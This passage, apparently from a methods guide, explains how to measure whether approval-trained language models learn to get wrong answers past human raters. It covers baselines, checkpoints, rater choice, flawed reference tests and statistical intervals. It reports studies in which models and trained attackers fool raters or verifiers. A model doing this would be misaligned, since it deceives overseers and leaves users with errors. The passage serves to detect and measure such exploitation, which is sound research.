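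A correctness-trained model is therefore an imperfect baseline. If its explanations have become unconvincing, raters will approve fewer of its wrong answers, and subtracting its false positive rate from the proxy-trained model's can overstate exploitation. Checking each model's true positive rate helps to detect this. If the correctness-trained model's true positive rate has fallen sharply, its low false positive rate is partly due to raters doubting its answers whether or not they are correct.

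### Holding the answers fixed

Another way to avoid this problem is to separate the answer from the writing. Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get maths problems right. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the final answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy after rewriting was 56.9%. A single prover trained on both goals reached only 22.3%, compared with 9.6% for the base model. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover may have done worse than the solver partly because it did not reason before writing its proof.

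Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. But an evaluator could adapt their method by training a translator on the approval proxy and having raters judge each solution in its original or rewritten form. Both versions would have the same final answers, so the same solutions would be wrong in each, and a higher false positive rate for the rewritten ones would have to come from how they were written. The comparison would not measure any effect of training on which wrong answers a model gives. The evaluator would also need to check that the translator preserves the final answers, as Kim and Lee's did in 99.8% of test cases.

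### Measuring at several checkpoints

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. Having raters judge several checkpoints shows when approval and correctness separate, which a comparison of the first and last versions can hide. In this invented example, raters accept 70% of the proxy-trained model's correct answers throughout:

| Training steps | Correctness | Approval | False positive rate, proxy-trained | False positive rate, correctness-trained |
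|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 64% | 55% | 42% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 45% |

The table's correctness and approval figures are for the proxy-trained model. Over the first 1,000 steps, approval rises 3 points, exactly as expected from a 10-point rise in correctness if raters judge as before. Approval then rises another 12 points while correctness stalls and then falls. The two false positive rates also diverge after step 1,000, so the later rise is specific to the proxy.

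A reader who compared only the first and last rows would miss the early gain in correctness, as they would in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics run. A developer who stopped at step 1,000 would have kept a real improvement.

Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped their correctness training early to get a less accurate but more readable model, but they knew of no principled way to choose when. A practical rule is to have raters judge several checkpoints and keep the last one before the false positive rate begins to rise. The evaluator should then measure that checkpoint again on new questions, because it may have looked best on the first sample partly by chance.

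Checkpoints can also show how much training it takes to fool a judge. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against their verifiers and counted the steps before each attack succeeded. After the first round, none of the three types of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover. Two types still worked against a verifier one thousandth the size of the prover until the fifth round. The equivalent for human raters would be the number of steps before the false positive rate rises by a chosen amount, such as 10 points.

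Pooling the checkpoints of a run cannot show whether quality declined towards the end. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors judged 200 comparisons drawn from all the checkpoints of one run. One preferred the trained model's response to a reference response in 70.0% of them, and the other in 71.5%. The pooled sample was enough for their purpose, which was to check an automatic judge.

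Judging every checkpoint of every model would be expensive. Even three checkpoints each for the proxy-trained and correctness-trained models, plus the initial model and one version of the misleading model, make eight sets of outputs. With 100 questions and one verdict per output, judging them takes 40 hours at three minutes per verdict, or about 133 hours at ten. An evaluator can instead compute correctness and the proxy reward automatically for every checkpoint, then hire raters only for the start, the end and the points where the two measures begin to diverge. Raters should see the checkpoints in random order, so that practice and fatigue affect them all equally.

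## Choosing the raters, their time limit and the reference check

A false positive rate compares a limited judgment by the rater with a stronger judgment of the same output by the reference check. The rate falls when raters have more time, skill or help, because they catch more errors. Mistakes in the reference check can raise or lower the rate even when the outputs stay the same. Two studies of the same pair of models could therefore report very different effects, and their results are hard to interpret without a description of both judgments.

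### People as time-limited targets

The practice of attacking people under a time limit comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked whether altered photographs that fool image classifiers also fool people. They altered each photograph so that ten neural networks would mislabel it, for instance by calling a cat a dog. Then they showed the photographs to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had them choose between two labels.

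The short exposure made small effects measurable. With plenty of time, people would have labelled nearly every unaltered photograph correctly, and a slight weakness might have gone undetected. At 65 milliseconds they already made some mistakes, so a small bias towards the wrong label changed their accuracy.

To check whether the alterations had simply spoiled the pictures, Elsayed and colleagues also showed photographs with the same alteration added upside down. These served as a control, much like the correctness-trained model in the previous section. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on them than on those with the upside-down alteration. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane altered to resemble a dog. They chose the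 label that the alteration favoured more often than chance.

Elsayed and colleagues could call the hurried answers mistakes because the alterations were too slight to change what a person sees without a time limit. Their reference was therefore unhurried human judgment. They point out that an experiment on fooling people who have unlimited time would need a better standard than human labels. Similarly, if untimed readers decide which answers to a text task are wrong, the study can detect mistakes made by hurried readers but not those made by the whole untimed panel.

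### Sandwiching

For language models, the idea of checking limited judges against stronger ones owes much to sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or their writing. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

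The experts have to stay out of the earlier stages because the experiment simulates a future in which no expert can check the model. A study of rater exploitation has a narrower aim but needs the same separation. If the reference check influences the proxy reward or the raters' instructions, the study no longer measures what happens when limited raters supervise a model on their own.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered four-option questions with a chat assistant, then answered different questions without it. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The rest came from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. For these, participants had five minutes for stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without the assistant, participants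 got 57.2% of the MMLU questions right, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. On QuALITY they got 48.6%, compared with 93.5% for untimed readers in earlier work.

Lack of knowledge and lack of time thus produced gaps of similar size, and an evaluator can limit raters in either way. Time is easier to control, because the same people can work with and without a limit. More time does little to help raters who lack the knowledge, so a study of specialist questions needs a separate group of experts.

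### What each choice about raters changes

The evaluator should start from the claim the study is meant to support. If the claim is about how far a developer's training data overstates quality, the raters should resemble the annotators who produced the data, with the same pay and minutes per item. If it is about harm to users, the raters should resemble the users, who may have more at stake and less patience.

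People with similar qualifications can differ greatly in skill. Of the five people Bowman and colleagues assigned to QuALITY, one fast reader scored 89% without the assistant, while the other four averaged 49%. On MMLU, one person scored 84% and the rest averaged 57%. They excluded both high scorers from the results because the design requires people who lack some skill that the model has. Including the fast reader would have raised average unassisted accuracy on QuALITY to about 57%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions created a selection effect. With panels this small, an evaluator who excludes anyone should report the results with and without that person.

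Experts may also need less time than non-experts. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024), which tests a method for choosing among a language model's candidate answers, reports a significant difference between the two groups in both speed and accuracy on 200 samples judged under time pressure. If an evaluator gives both groups three minutes, they may therefore differ in how rushed they are as well as in what they know.

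Access to sources and tools can matter as much as skill. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study raised their accuracy on QuALITY from 48.6% to 76.8% with the chat assistant. Many asked it for a quotation and then searched the story for those words. The assistant also sometimes misled them with confident claims that they had no way to check. If raters may consult another model, the study measures how well the rater and model together resist exploitation, which is worth knowing only if real raters or users work that way.

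Help that lets people check answers faster does not necessarily help them catch wrong ones. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students verified language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the supporting facts cut the average time by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds. The researchers report accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, and they link their results to evidence that misleading citations lead people to trust answers they should reject. A study that reported only speed and overall accuracy could miss that harm.

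Screening matters because raters who accept everything reduce the measured rise in the false positive rate. If they make up a fifth of the panel, and the other raters' rate rises from 40% to 60%, the measured rise is 16 points instead of 20. A simple attention check may not find them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), all 19 participants passed the attention check, but the researchers recorded at least one violation for seven of them.

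A fair screening test uses practice outputs that don't count towards the results. An evaluator might instead drop raters who did badly on the initial model's outputs, but keep the other raters' verdicts on those outputs in the comparison. Some of the remaining raters will have done well by luck, which won't carry over to the trained model's outputs, so errors will seem to rise after training even if training had no effect.

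Pay influences both effort and leniency. Paying per item encourages raters to rush, and paying by the hour removes that incentive. Bowman and colleagues paid at least $20 an hour with no bonus for accuracy, and judged from the questions and comments they received that everyone had made a serious effort. Bonuses can't make up for too little time. Pang and colleagues, who created QuALITY, found that people with strong incentives still could not answer reliably with only 45 seconds of access to the passage.

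If a rater loses L_w for accepting a wrong output and L_c for rejecting a correct one, accepting has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the output is correct exceeds L_w / (L_w + L_c). With equal losses, this threshold is 50%. If accepting a wrong output costs the rater $3 and rejecting a correct one costs $1, the threshold rises to 75%, and both t and f will be lower. The evaluator can choose losses that match real use, where accepting a faulty program may do far more harm than rejecting a good one, but has to keep them the same for both models.

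The false positive rate also depends on how the evaluator treats unsure raters, as comparing Wen and colleagues' study with Kirchner and colleagues' showed. The evaluator can calculate two rates from the same data by asking each rater for a forced verdict and then for a confidence rating that includes "I was guessing". The first rate uses the forced verdicts as given, and the second, stricter rate counts guesses as rejections.

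The wording of the task matters too, because people can notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. The experts agreed with the planted errors much less than with the correct ratings. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI output contained a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Those changes alone would have given little sign that the experts could tell the two apart. Asking raters directly whether the output is correct is a better way to measure acceptance.

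Raters should also not learn the right answer after each verdict, since feedback could teach them a model's habits partway through the study. Bowman and colleagues revealed the answers to help participants find good strategies, but accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

### Using several time limits

With a single time limit, an evaluator cannot tell whether training produced errors that people miss in a hurry or errors that survive careful checking. In this invented example, two trained models have identical false positive rates at one minute and at three:

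| Time per output | Initial model | Trained model A | Trained model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 minutes | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 15 minutes | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| No limit | 10% | 12% | 45% |

Model A's wrong answers take longer to check, but raters who have the time catch nearly all of them. The developer could respond by giving annotators more time. That would help much less with model B, since raters with no time limit still accept 45% of its wrong answers.

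A very short limit is also a poor choice. In the table, raters given one minute accept more than half of the initial model's wrong answers, so the rise is only 5 points for either model. The size of the effect at one limit is therefore a weak guide to its size at another. A small pilot with the initial model can identify a limit at which raters catch many but not all errors. Elsayed and colleagues chose their exposure time for a similar reason.

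The simplest design assigns each output to a time limit at random and shows it to a rater only once. Alternatively, a rater can give a verdict after three minutes and then continue for as long as they like. This needs fewer people and shows which verdicts change, but someone who has committed to a verdict may be reluctant to withdraw it. In either design, the evaluator should pay raters by the hour when there is no time limit and record how long they spend, because people stop at very different points. Completion times in *Justified or Just Convincing?* ranged from 16 to 40 minutes.

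The reference check needs to be most accurate for the untimed condition. With a three-minute limit, raters may make so many mistakes that a few errors in the answer key hardly matter. Untimed raters might accept only 10% of the answers that the key marks wrong, and much of that 10% could be correct answers that the key mislabels.

### Choosing the reference check

No reference is the truth itself. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an ideal criterion for a successful attack, which researchers usually cannot observe, from the judge that stands in for it. The usual references differ in where they fall short of that ideal:

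| Reference check | Suited to | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Panel without a time limit | Questions about a text that anyone can read in full | A persuasive answer misleads the panel as well as the raters |
| Experts | Specialist questions and open-ended work | Experts share a blind spot or defer to a plausible output |
| Answer key | Questions with one short answer | The key is wrong, or omits a valid alternative |
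| Test suite | Programs | Tests miss faults, or demand details that the task never mentioned |
| Formal proof | Mathematics and some software | The formal statement differs from the original question |

A formal proof is the strictest of these checks. A program tests every step against fixed logical rules, so persuasive writing can't affect the verdict. But someone has to translate the question into a formal language, and if the translation is wrong, even a flawless proof doesn't answer the original question. Few tasks suit this method. It also works best as evidence that an output is right, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the output is wrong.

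Experts are more flexible, but they miss errors too. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings, if an agreement score of 2 or below counts as a flag. A panel that performed like this would be a poor reference for raters who were good at the task.

To protect the experts' judgment, an evaluator can blind them to which model wrote an output and what the raters said about it. If a question has a short answer, the experts can also answer it themselves without seeing the model's argument, so that the argument cannot persuade them. Bowman and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which teams of people and AI did worse when people saw the system's answer before attempting the problem. When experts judge a program, they can write tests from the problem statement before they open the code.

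When three experts judge independently, a majority vote corrects mistakes that only one of them makes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. That benefit disappears if all three misjudge the same outputs. In Bowman and colleagues' study, combining the answers of four unassisted participants, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy on QuALITY only from 48.6% to 50.0%, probably because all four had too little time to find the evidence. When participants had the assistant, combining their answers raised accuracy from 76.8% to 86.0%.

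When experts disagree, another expert can examine their reasons and settle the case, which is called adjudication. Adjudication misses mistakes that all the experts make, so the adjudicator should also review a random sample of outputs on which they agreed.

### Tests that reject correct work

Even careful expert review can leave many errors in a reference. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in real open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping those that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.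 OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject working fixes.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description omitted. In one such case, the original programmer had repaired three faults at once, but the task described only one of them. Another 5.1% had other problems.

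OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are one reason for such failures, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least about 16% of the 500 are flawed. In the same publication, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the endorsement after finding that roughly 30% of that set's tasks were broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

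Such errors can look like exploitation even if they are equally common before and after training. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, raters accept 30% of the wrong ones, and the reference rejects 30% of the correct ones. Of every 100 outputs, the 50 wrong ones and 15 correct ones fail the check. If raters accept 80% of correct outputs, they accept 12 of these 15 and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The measured false positive rate is then 27/65, or 41.5%, although the true rate is 30%.

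Now suppose training makes correct outputs clearer, so that raters accept 95% of them, and changes nothing else. Raters then accept 14.25 of the 15 misclassified outputs on average, and the measured rate rises to 29.25/65, or 45.0%. An evaluator would report this 3.5-point rise in accepted wrong answers as evidence of harm, although no wrong answer had become more convincing.

The opposite can happen if training teaches a model details that the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In its reasoning for one task, the model recalled a parameter from release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the task never mentioned it. If the trained model knows such details and the initial model doesn't, the reference rejects fewer of the trained model's correct outputs. This lowers the trained model's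 measured false positive rate, which can hide a real increase.

### Tests that pass wrong work

Test suites also let wrong programs through. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system for solving programming contest problems, estimates how often this happens in APPS, the collection that Wen and colleagues used. The researchers took 50 APPS problems that one of their models had apparently solved and, for each, examined by hand one program that had passed all the tests. They judged 60% of these programs wrong, or 70% when they included programs that were correct but too slow.

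The AlphaCode researchers call this a false positive rate, but it is the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can differ greatly from the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a model writes 1,000 wrong programs and 10 correct ones, and the tests pass 15 of the wrong ones and all of the correct ones. Then 60% of the passing programs are wrong, even though the tests rejected 98.5% of the wrong programs. The AlphaCode model had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass by luck. The share is probably lower with one program per problem, as in Wen and colleagues' study, but it is unlikely to be zero, so some of the programs they counted as correct were probably wrong.

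More tests catch more wrong programs. For their own collection, CodeContests, the AlphaCode researchers altered existing test inputs and ran 30 correct solutions on each new input. They kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems whose tests were still too few or too uniform. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to about 204, and the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%. However, 46% of passing programs were still either wrong or too slow.

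If the wrong outputs that pass the reference check are no more convincing than the ones that fail, the measured false positive rate stays accurate, because every output that fails is still wrong. Measured correctness will be too high and the measured true positive rate too low. But a program that fails only in a rare case is likely to get past both the test suite and a rater. Suppose raters accept 60% of the wrong programs that the tests miss and 20% of the wrong programs that the tests catch. If the tests miss a quarter of all wrong programs, the actual false positive rate is 30%. If training makes faults subtler, so that the tests miss half, the actual rate rises to 40%. The measured rate is 20% in both cases, because it includes only the programs that the tests caught. A weak test suite can therefore hide the kind of exploitation that the study is meant to measure.

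### Correcting for an imperfect reference

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an established one that also makes mistakes. A method by Staquet and colleagues recovers the new test's error rates from the known error rates of the established one. For rater exploitation, the rater takes the place of the new test and the reference check that of the established one. Four quantities are needed, each as a proportion:

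- A, the share of outputs that raters accept
- P, the share that pass the reference
- B, the share that do both
- s, the share of truly correct outputs that pass the reference

The corrected false positive rate is

f = (sA − B) / (s − P)

If the reference passes no wrong outputs, B is s times the share of outputs that are correct and accepted by raters. Subtracting B from sA therefore leaves s times the share that are wrong and accepted. Likewise, subtracting P from s leaves s times the share that are wrong. Dividing the first result by the second gives f. If the reference also passes some wrong outputs, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the formula still holds.

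In the earlier example, s is 0.70 and P is 0.35. Before training, A is 0.55 and B is 0.28, so f = (0.385 − 0.28)/0.35 = 0.30. After training, A is 0.625 and B is 0.3325, so f = (0.4375 − 0.3325)/0.35 = 0.30. Because f is unchanged, the spurious rise of 3.5 points disappears.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested Staquet's method on simulated data and compared it with Brenner's. Staquet's was more accurate as long as the two tests made their mistakes independently. It sometimes gave impossible results, such as a rate above 1, when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the simulated patients had the disease. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* argues that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues misread Brenner's equations, which weakens the comparison but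 not Staquet's formula.

Both methods failed when the mistakes were related. In the subtle-faults example, where the tests pass every correct program, the corrected figure is 20% before and after training, the same as the uncorrected one. No adjustment of this kind can replace a test suite that catches the faults. The risk of related mistakes is also high when raters and reference experts read the same persuasive argument. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* offers a correction for medical studies in which both tests depend on fallible expert readings, but the correction requires an estimate of how consistently experts read the same case. The best way to get one is to have several experts judge each case.

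The correction also depends on knowing s. If the evaluator in the example believed that the reference passed 80% of correct outputs rather than 70%, the corrected rates would be 35.6% and 37.2%, and about half of the spurious rise would remain. In one of the clinical datasets that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed, the correction raised a test's estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89, using error rates for the reference from an earlier study. An evaluator who uses error rates from another study should repeat the calculation over the plausible range.

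It is better to estimate s directly, by having experts re-examine a random sample of each model's outputs, both those that passed the reference and those that failed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a correction based on error rates from a convenience sample can be wrong if some kinds of item are harder to label than others. Neither OpenAI's audit nor the AlphaCode estimate can supply s. OpenAI reports the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct fixes that those tests reject, and the AlphaCode researchers examined only programs that had passed.

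The evaluator needs to estimate the reference's error rate separately for each model because training may change it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies a related correction to an AI judge, measured the judge's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and assumed that they held for all 65,704 pairs in the study. Making the same assumption in a comparison before and after training would rule out a change in the reference's error rate, which is one of the explanations the evaluator needs to test.

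## Selecting outputs and computing the uncertainty

Even with a perfect reference check, the false positive rates before and after training are computed on different sets of wrong outputs. If training mainly corrects obvious mistakes, the rate rises even though no answer has become more convincing.

Suppose the initial model answers 100 of 200 questions wrongly. Sixty of its errors are obvious, and raters accept 20% of them. The other 40 are subtle, and raters accept 70%. Training then corrects 40 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else:

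| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60, of which raters accept 12 | 20, of which raters accept 4 |
| Subtle errors | 40, of which raters accept 28 | 40, of which raters accept 28 |
| All errors | 100, of which raters accept 40 | 60, of which raters accept 32 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 53% |
| Accepted wrong answers per 100 questions | 20 | 16 |

An evaluator who reported only the false positive rate would describe this improvement as a 13-point increase in exploitation.

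Errors seem to become harder to catch as models become more capable. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models made more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern in advanced maths, where three judges identified a weaker model's errors more easily than those of two stronger models. The judges in both studies were language models, and neither study compared one model before and after training. But nobody had trained the solvers against these judges, so a judge's false positive rate can be higher without the solver having learned to fool that judge.

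### What the both-wrong subset removes

In the example, the both-wrong subset is the 60 questions that the trained model still gets wrong. Raters accept 32 of the initial model's answers to these questions and 32 of the trained model's, so the measured change is zero, as it should be. Zhou and colleagues similarly compared error detection only on problems where every solver had produced at least one wrong solution.

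Both models' errors in the subset come from the same questions, but the errors themselves can differ, because a model can make different mistakes on the same question from one attempt to the next. Suppose that on every question a third of the initial model's answers are correct, a third are obviously wrong and a third are subtly wrong, with the same acceptance rates as before. Training turns the obvious errors into correct answers and leaves the subtle errors unchanged. On the both-wrong questions, raters accept 45% of the initial model's errors, because half of them are obvious, and 70% of the trained model's errors, because all of them are subtle. The false positive rate rises by 25 points on identical questions, even though accepted wrong answers fall from 30 to 23 per 100 questions.

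That cannot fully explain Wen and colleagues' results, because correctness barely changed in their study and accepted wrong answers became more common overall. But it could easily mislead an evaluator whose model did improve. To check for it, the evaluator can sample many answers per question from the initial model and see whether the trained model's convincing errors were already among them.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) applies this kind of check to programming. It compares small models trained on rewards from a weak test suite with models trained on a much larger one. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, then stayed flat in two model families and declined in a third. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that this is consistent with training selecting existing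 errors rather than teaching new ones. The runs lasted only 400 steps and involved no human raters. Selecting existing errors can still be rater exploitation if training on approval makes the convincing ones more frequent, so that raters accept more wrong answers.

A new wrong answer may also be closer to correct than the old one, as in two of the four pairs of programs for which Wen and colleagues give full test results. To allow for this, an evaluator can group programs by pass rate, for example separating those that fail most tests from those that fail only a few, and compare the old and new false positive rates within each group. If the rate rises in every group, the increase is less likely to be due to answers being closer to correct.

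Finally, the subset measures only whether raters accept more or fewer errors on questions both models get wrong. Because it excludes questions that only one model gets wrong, it leaves out new errors on questions the model used to get right and corrections of errors that raters used to accept. Both also change the number of accepted wrong answers, so evaluators should also report accepted wrong answers per 100 questions, which is closer to what a user experiences.

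### How Wen and colleagues drew their sample

Wen and colleagues chose their 250 questions for each dataset in two steps rather than in a single random draw. They first took 200 questions on which the initial and trained models were either both right or both wrong, balancing correct and incorrect outputs. That should have given them about 100 questions that both models got wrong. They then drew 50 more from the questions that only one model got right.

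This sample does not represent the models' usual performance. Chandna and colleagues measured the initial programming model's accuracy at 35%, so a sample in which about half the programs are correct would make it look much better than it is. When Wen and colleagues calculated correctness, approval and total error, they corrected for this by weighting each question according to how they had sampled it.

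For example, suppose both models are right on 25% of all questions, both are wrong on 55%, and only one is right on 20%. Raters approve 80%, 30% and 50% of one model's outputs in these groups. If the sample contains 100, 100 and 50 questions from the three groups, the unweighted approval rate is 54%. Weighting each group by its share of all questions gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.55 × 30% + 0.20 × 50%, or 46.5%. The false positive rate on the both-wrong subset needs no weighting if every both-wrong question had the same chance of selection.

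The design provides many direct comparisons between wrong answers but little information about new errors, since the 50 differing questions include corrections as well as new errors. An evaluator with an automatic reference check should run it on the whole test set before choosing questions for the raters. This gives a more precise estimate of correctness and the exact share of questions in each group, so the evaluator can fix the weights before any rater starts work. In a footnote, Wen and colleagues say they focused on a different set of questions earlier in the human study and later reweighted the results.

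### Rough intervals for the published increases

With about 100 both-wrong questions, the published increases are much less precise than their decimal places suggest. If f₀ and f₁ are the false positive rates before and after training and n is the number of wrong outputs per model, the standard error of the difference is roughly

SE = √[f₀(1 − f₀)/n + f₁(1 − f₁)/n]

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error of the difference whenever researchers compare two language models. The usual 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true difference.

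For programming, the formula gives an interval of about 5 to 32 points around the 18.3-point increase. For the reading task, it gives about 11 to 38 points with the task-specific reward and 10 to 37 with the general one. These intervals are rough calculations from the published rates, not Wen and colleagues' own figures, and they don't account for each rater having judged many outputs. All three exclude zero but are wide enough to include both a modest effect and a very large one.

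The number of verdicts may also have been smaller than 100, because no whole number of acceptances out of 100 gives a rate of 29.6%. If every verdict counted equally, the smallest number of verdicts per model that fits both programming rates is 71, with 21 acceptances before training and 34 after. The interval would then be about 3 to 34 points.

The formula also treats the two models' outputs as unrelated, although both models answer the same questions. If raters tend to accept both models' errors on some questions and reject both on others, comparing the verdicts question by question reduces the noise. Miller recommends this paired analysis, which subtracts 2 × SE₀ × SE₁ × (the correlation between the scores) from the squared standard error. With a correlation of 0.3, the programming interval based on 100 questions would narrow to about 7 to 29 points.

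### Raters vary as well as questions

Repeated judgments usually have the opposite effect and widen the interval. Two verdicts from the same person share that person's habits, and two questions about the same passage share its difficulties, so either pair provides less information than two unrelated verdicts. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

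The difference is even larger in Zhang's results. He audited all 2,821 programs from one model family that the weak tests had rewarded but that were marked wrong, and judged that 47.6% were actually wrong and the rest had been marked wrong because of faulty tests. If the programs were independent, the 95% interval would be less than 4 points wide. Because many programs were attempts at the same task, Zhang resampled whole tasks instead and obtained an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%.

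When the same raters judge outputs from before and after training, differences in leniency mostly cancel, because a lenient rater accepts more errors from both models. But training the model may raise some raters' false positive rates more than others', and that variation doesn't cancel. If the rise has a standard deviation of 15 points across raters, having ten raters adds 0.15²/10 to the squared standard error, and the programming interval widens to about 2 to 35 points. With 35 raters, as in the reading task, the interval for the task-specific reward hardly changes.

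More questions would not solve this problem for programming because, under the same assumption, ten raters would leave an uncertainty of about 9 points in either direction even if they judged an unlimited number of programs. The published estimate of the rise in total error, which has a p-value of 0.049, is also imprecise with only ten raters. If the average rise per rater was close to the overall 14.4 points, that p-value corresponds to an interval from just above zero to about 29 points.

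An evaluator can allow for both kinds of variation with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an average effect and how much it varies between groups. Fitted to wrong outputs only, it could take this form:

log-odds of acceptance = a + bT + (u_r + v_r T) + (w_q + x_q T)

T is 1 for the trained model's outputs and 0 for the initial model's. For each rater r, u_r is the rater's general leniency, and v_r is how much the effect of training on that rater differs from the average. The terms w_q and x_q are the corresponding terms for each question q. The main result is b, the average effect of training. Because b is a change in log-odds, ln[f/(1 − f)], the evaluator should convert it into percentage points for readers.

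*Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a similar analysis to test whether language models judging answers to medical image questions are more likely to accept their own errors. The analysis includes only answers known to be wrong, and it separates each judge's general permissiveness from how easy each answering model's errors are to accept.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model with only u_r and w_q to measure how reliable people's ratings of dialogues are, which is reasonable for that purpose. But when comparing two models, leaving out v_r and x_q assumes that training affects every rater and question equally. If it doesn't, the interval for b will be too narrow. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which studies sample sizes in language research, includes all four terms. Separating the question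 terms from chance variation usually takes several verdicts on each output, and ten raters give only a rough estimate of how much v_r varies.

The bootstrap is an alternative that requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. The evaluator repeatedly draws new samples from the study's own data and observes how much the result changes:

1. Draw as many questions as the study had, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep both models' answers to each question together.
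2. Draw as many raters as the study had in the same way.
3. Count each verdict as many times as its question was drawn, multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn.
4. Calculate the change in the false positive rate.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much the second step matters. They used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and simulated a comparison between a model that matched the raters and a worse one with 30% of its ratings randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.045 when they resampled whole raters and 0.019 when they resampled ratings within each conversation without tracking who had given them. For online comments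 that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

With very few raters, an evaluator should also show each person's result and recalculate the effect with each rater left out in turn. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports these checks for a study with four raters. All four scored the AI system higher than human audiologists, and the difference remained when any one rater was left out, though its size ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points on the rating scale. Such checks can show that no single rater produced the result, but not that four other people would have given a similar one.

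### How many outputs and raters

An evaluator can use the same quantities to plan a study. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of obtaining a significant result if the true effect has a specified size. With one verdict per output and unrelated verdicts, Miller's formula for the number of outputs per model reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₀(1 − f₀) + f₁(1 − f₁)] / (f₁ − f₀)²

Detecting a rise from 29.6% to 47.9%, as in the programming task, takes about 107 wrong outputs from each model. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required. Both numbers increase if the effect varies between raters. The table again assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, and that each rater judges equal numbers of outputs from both models:

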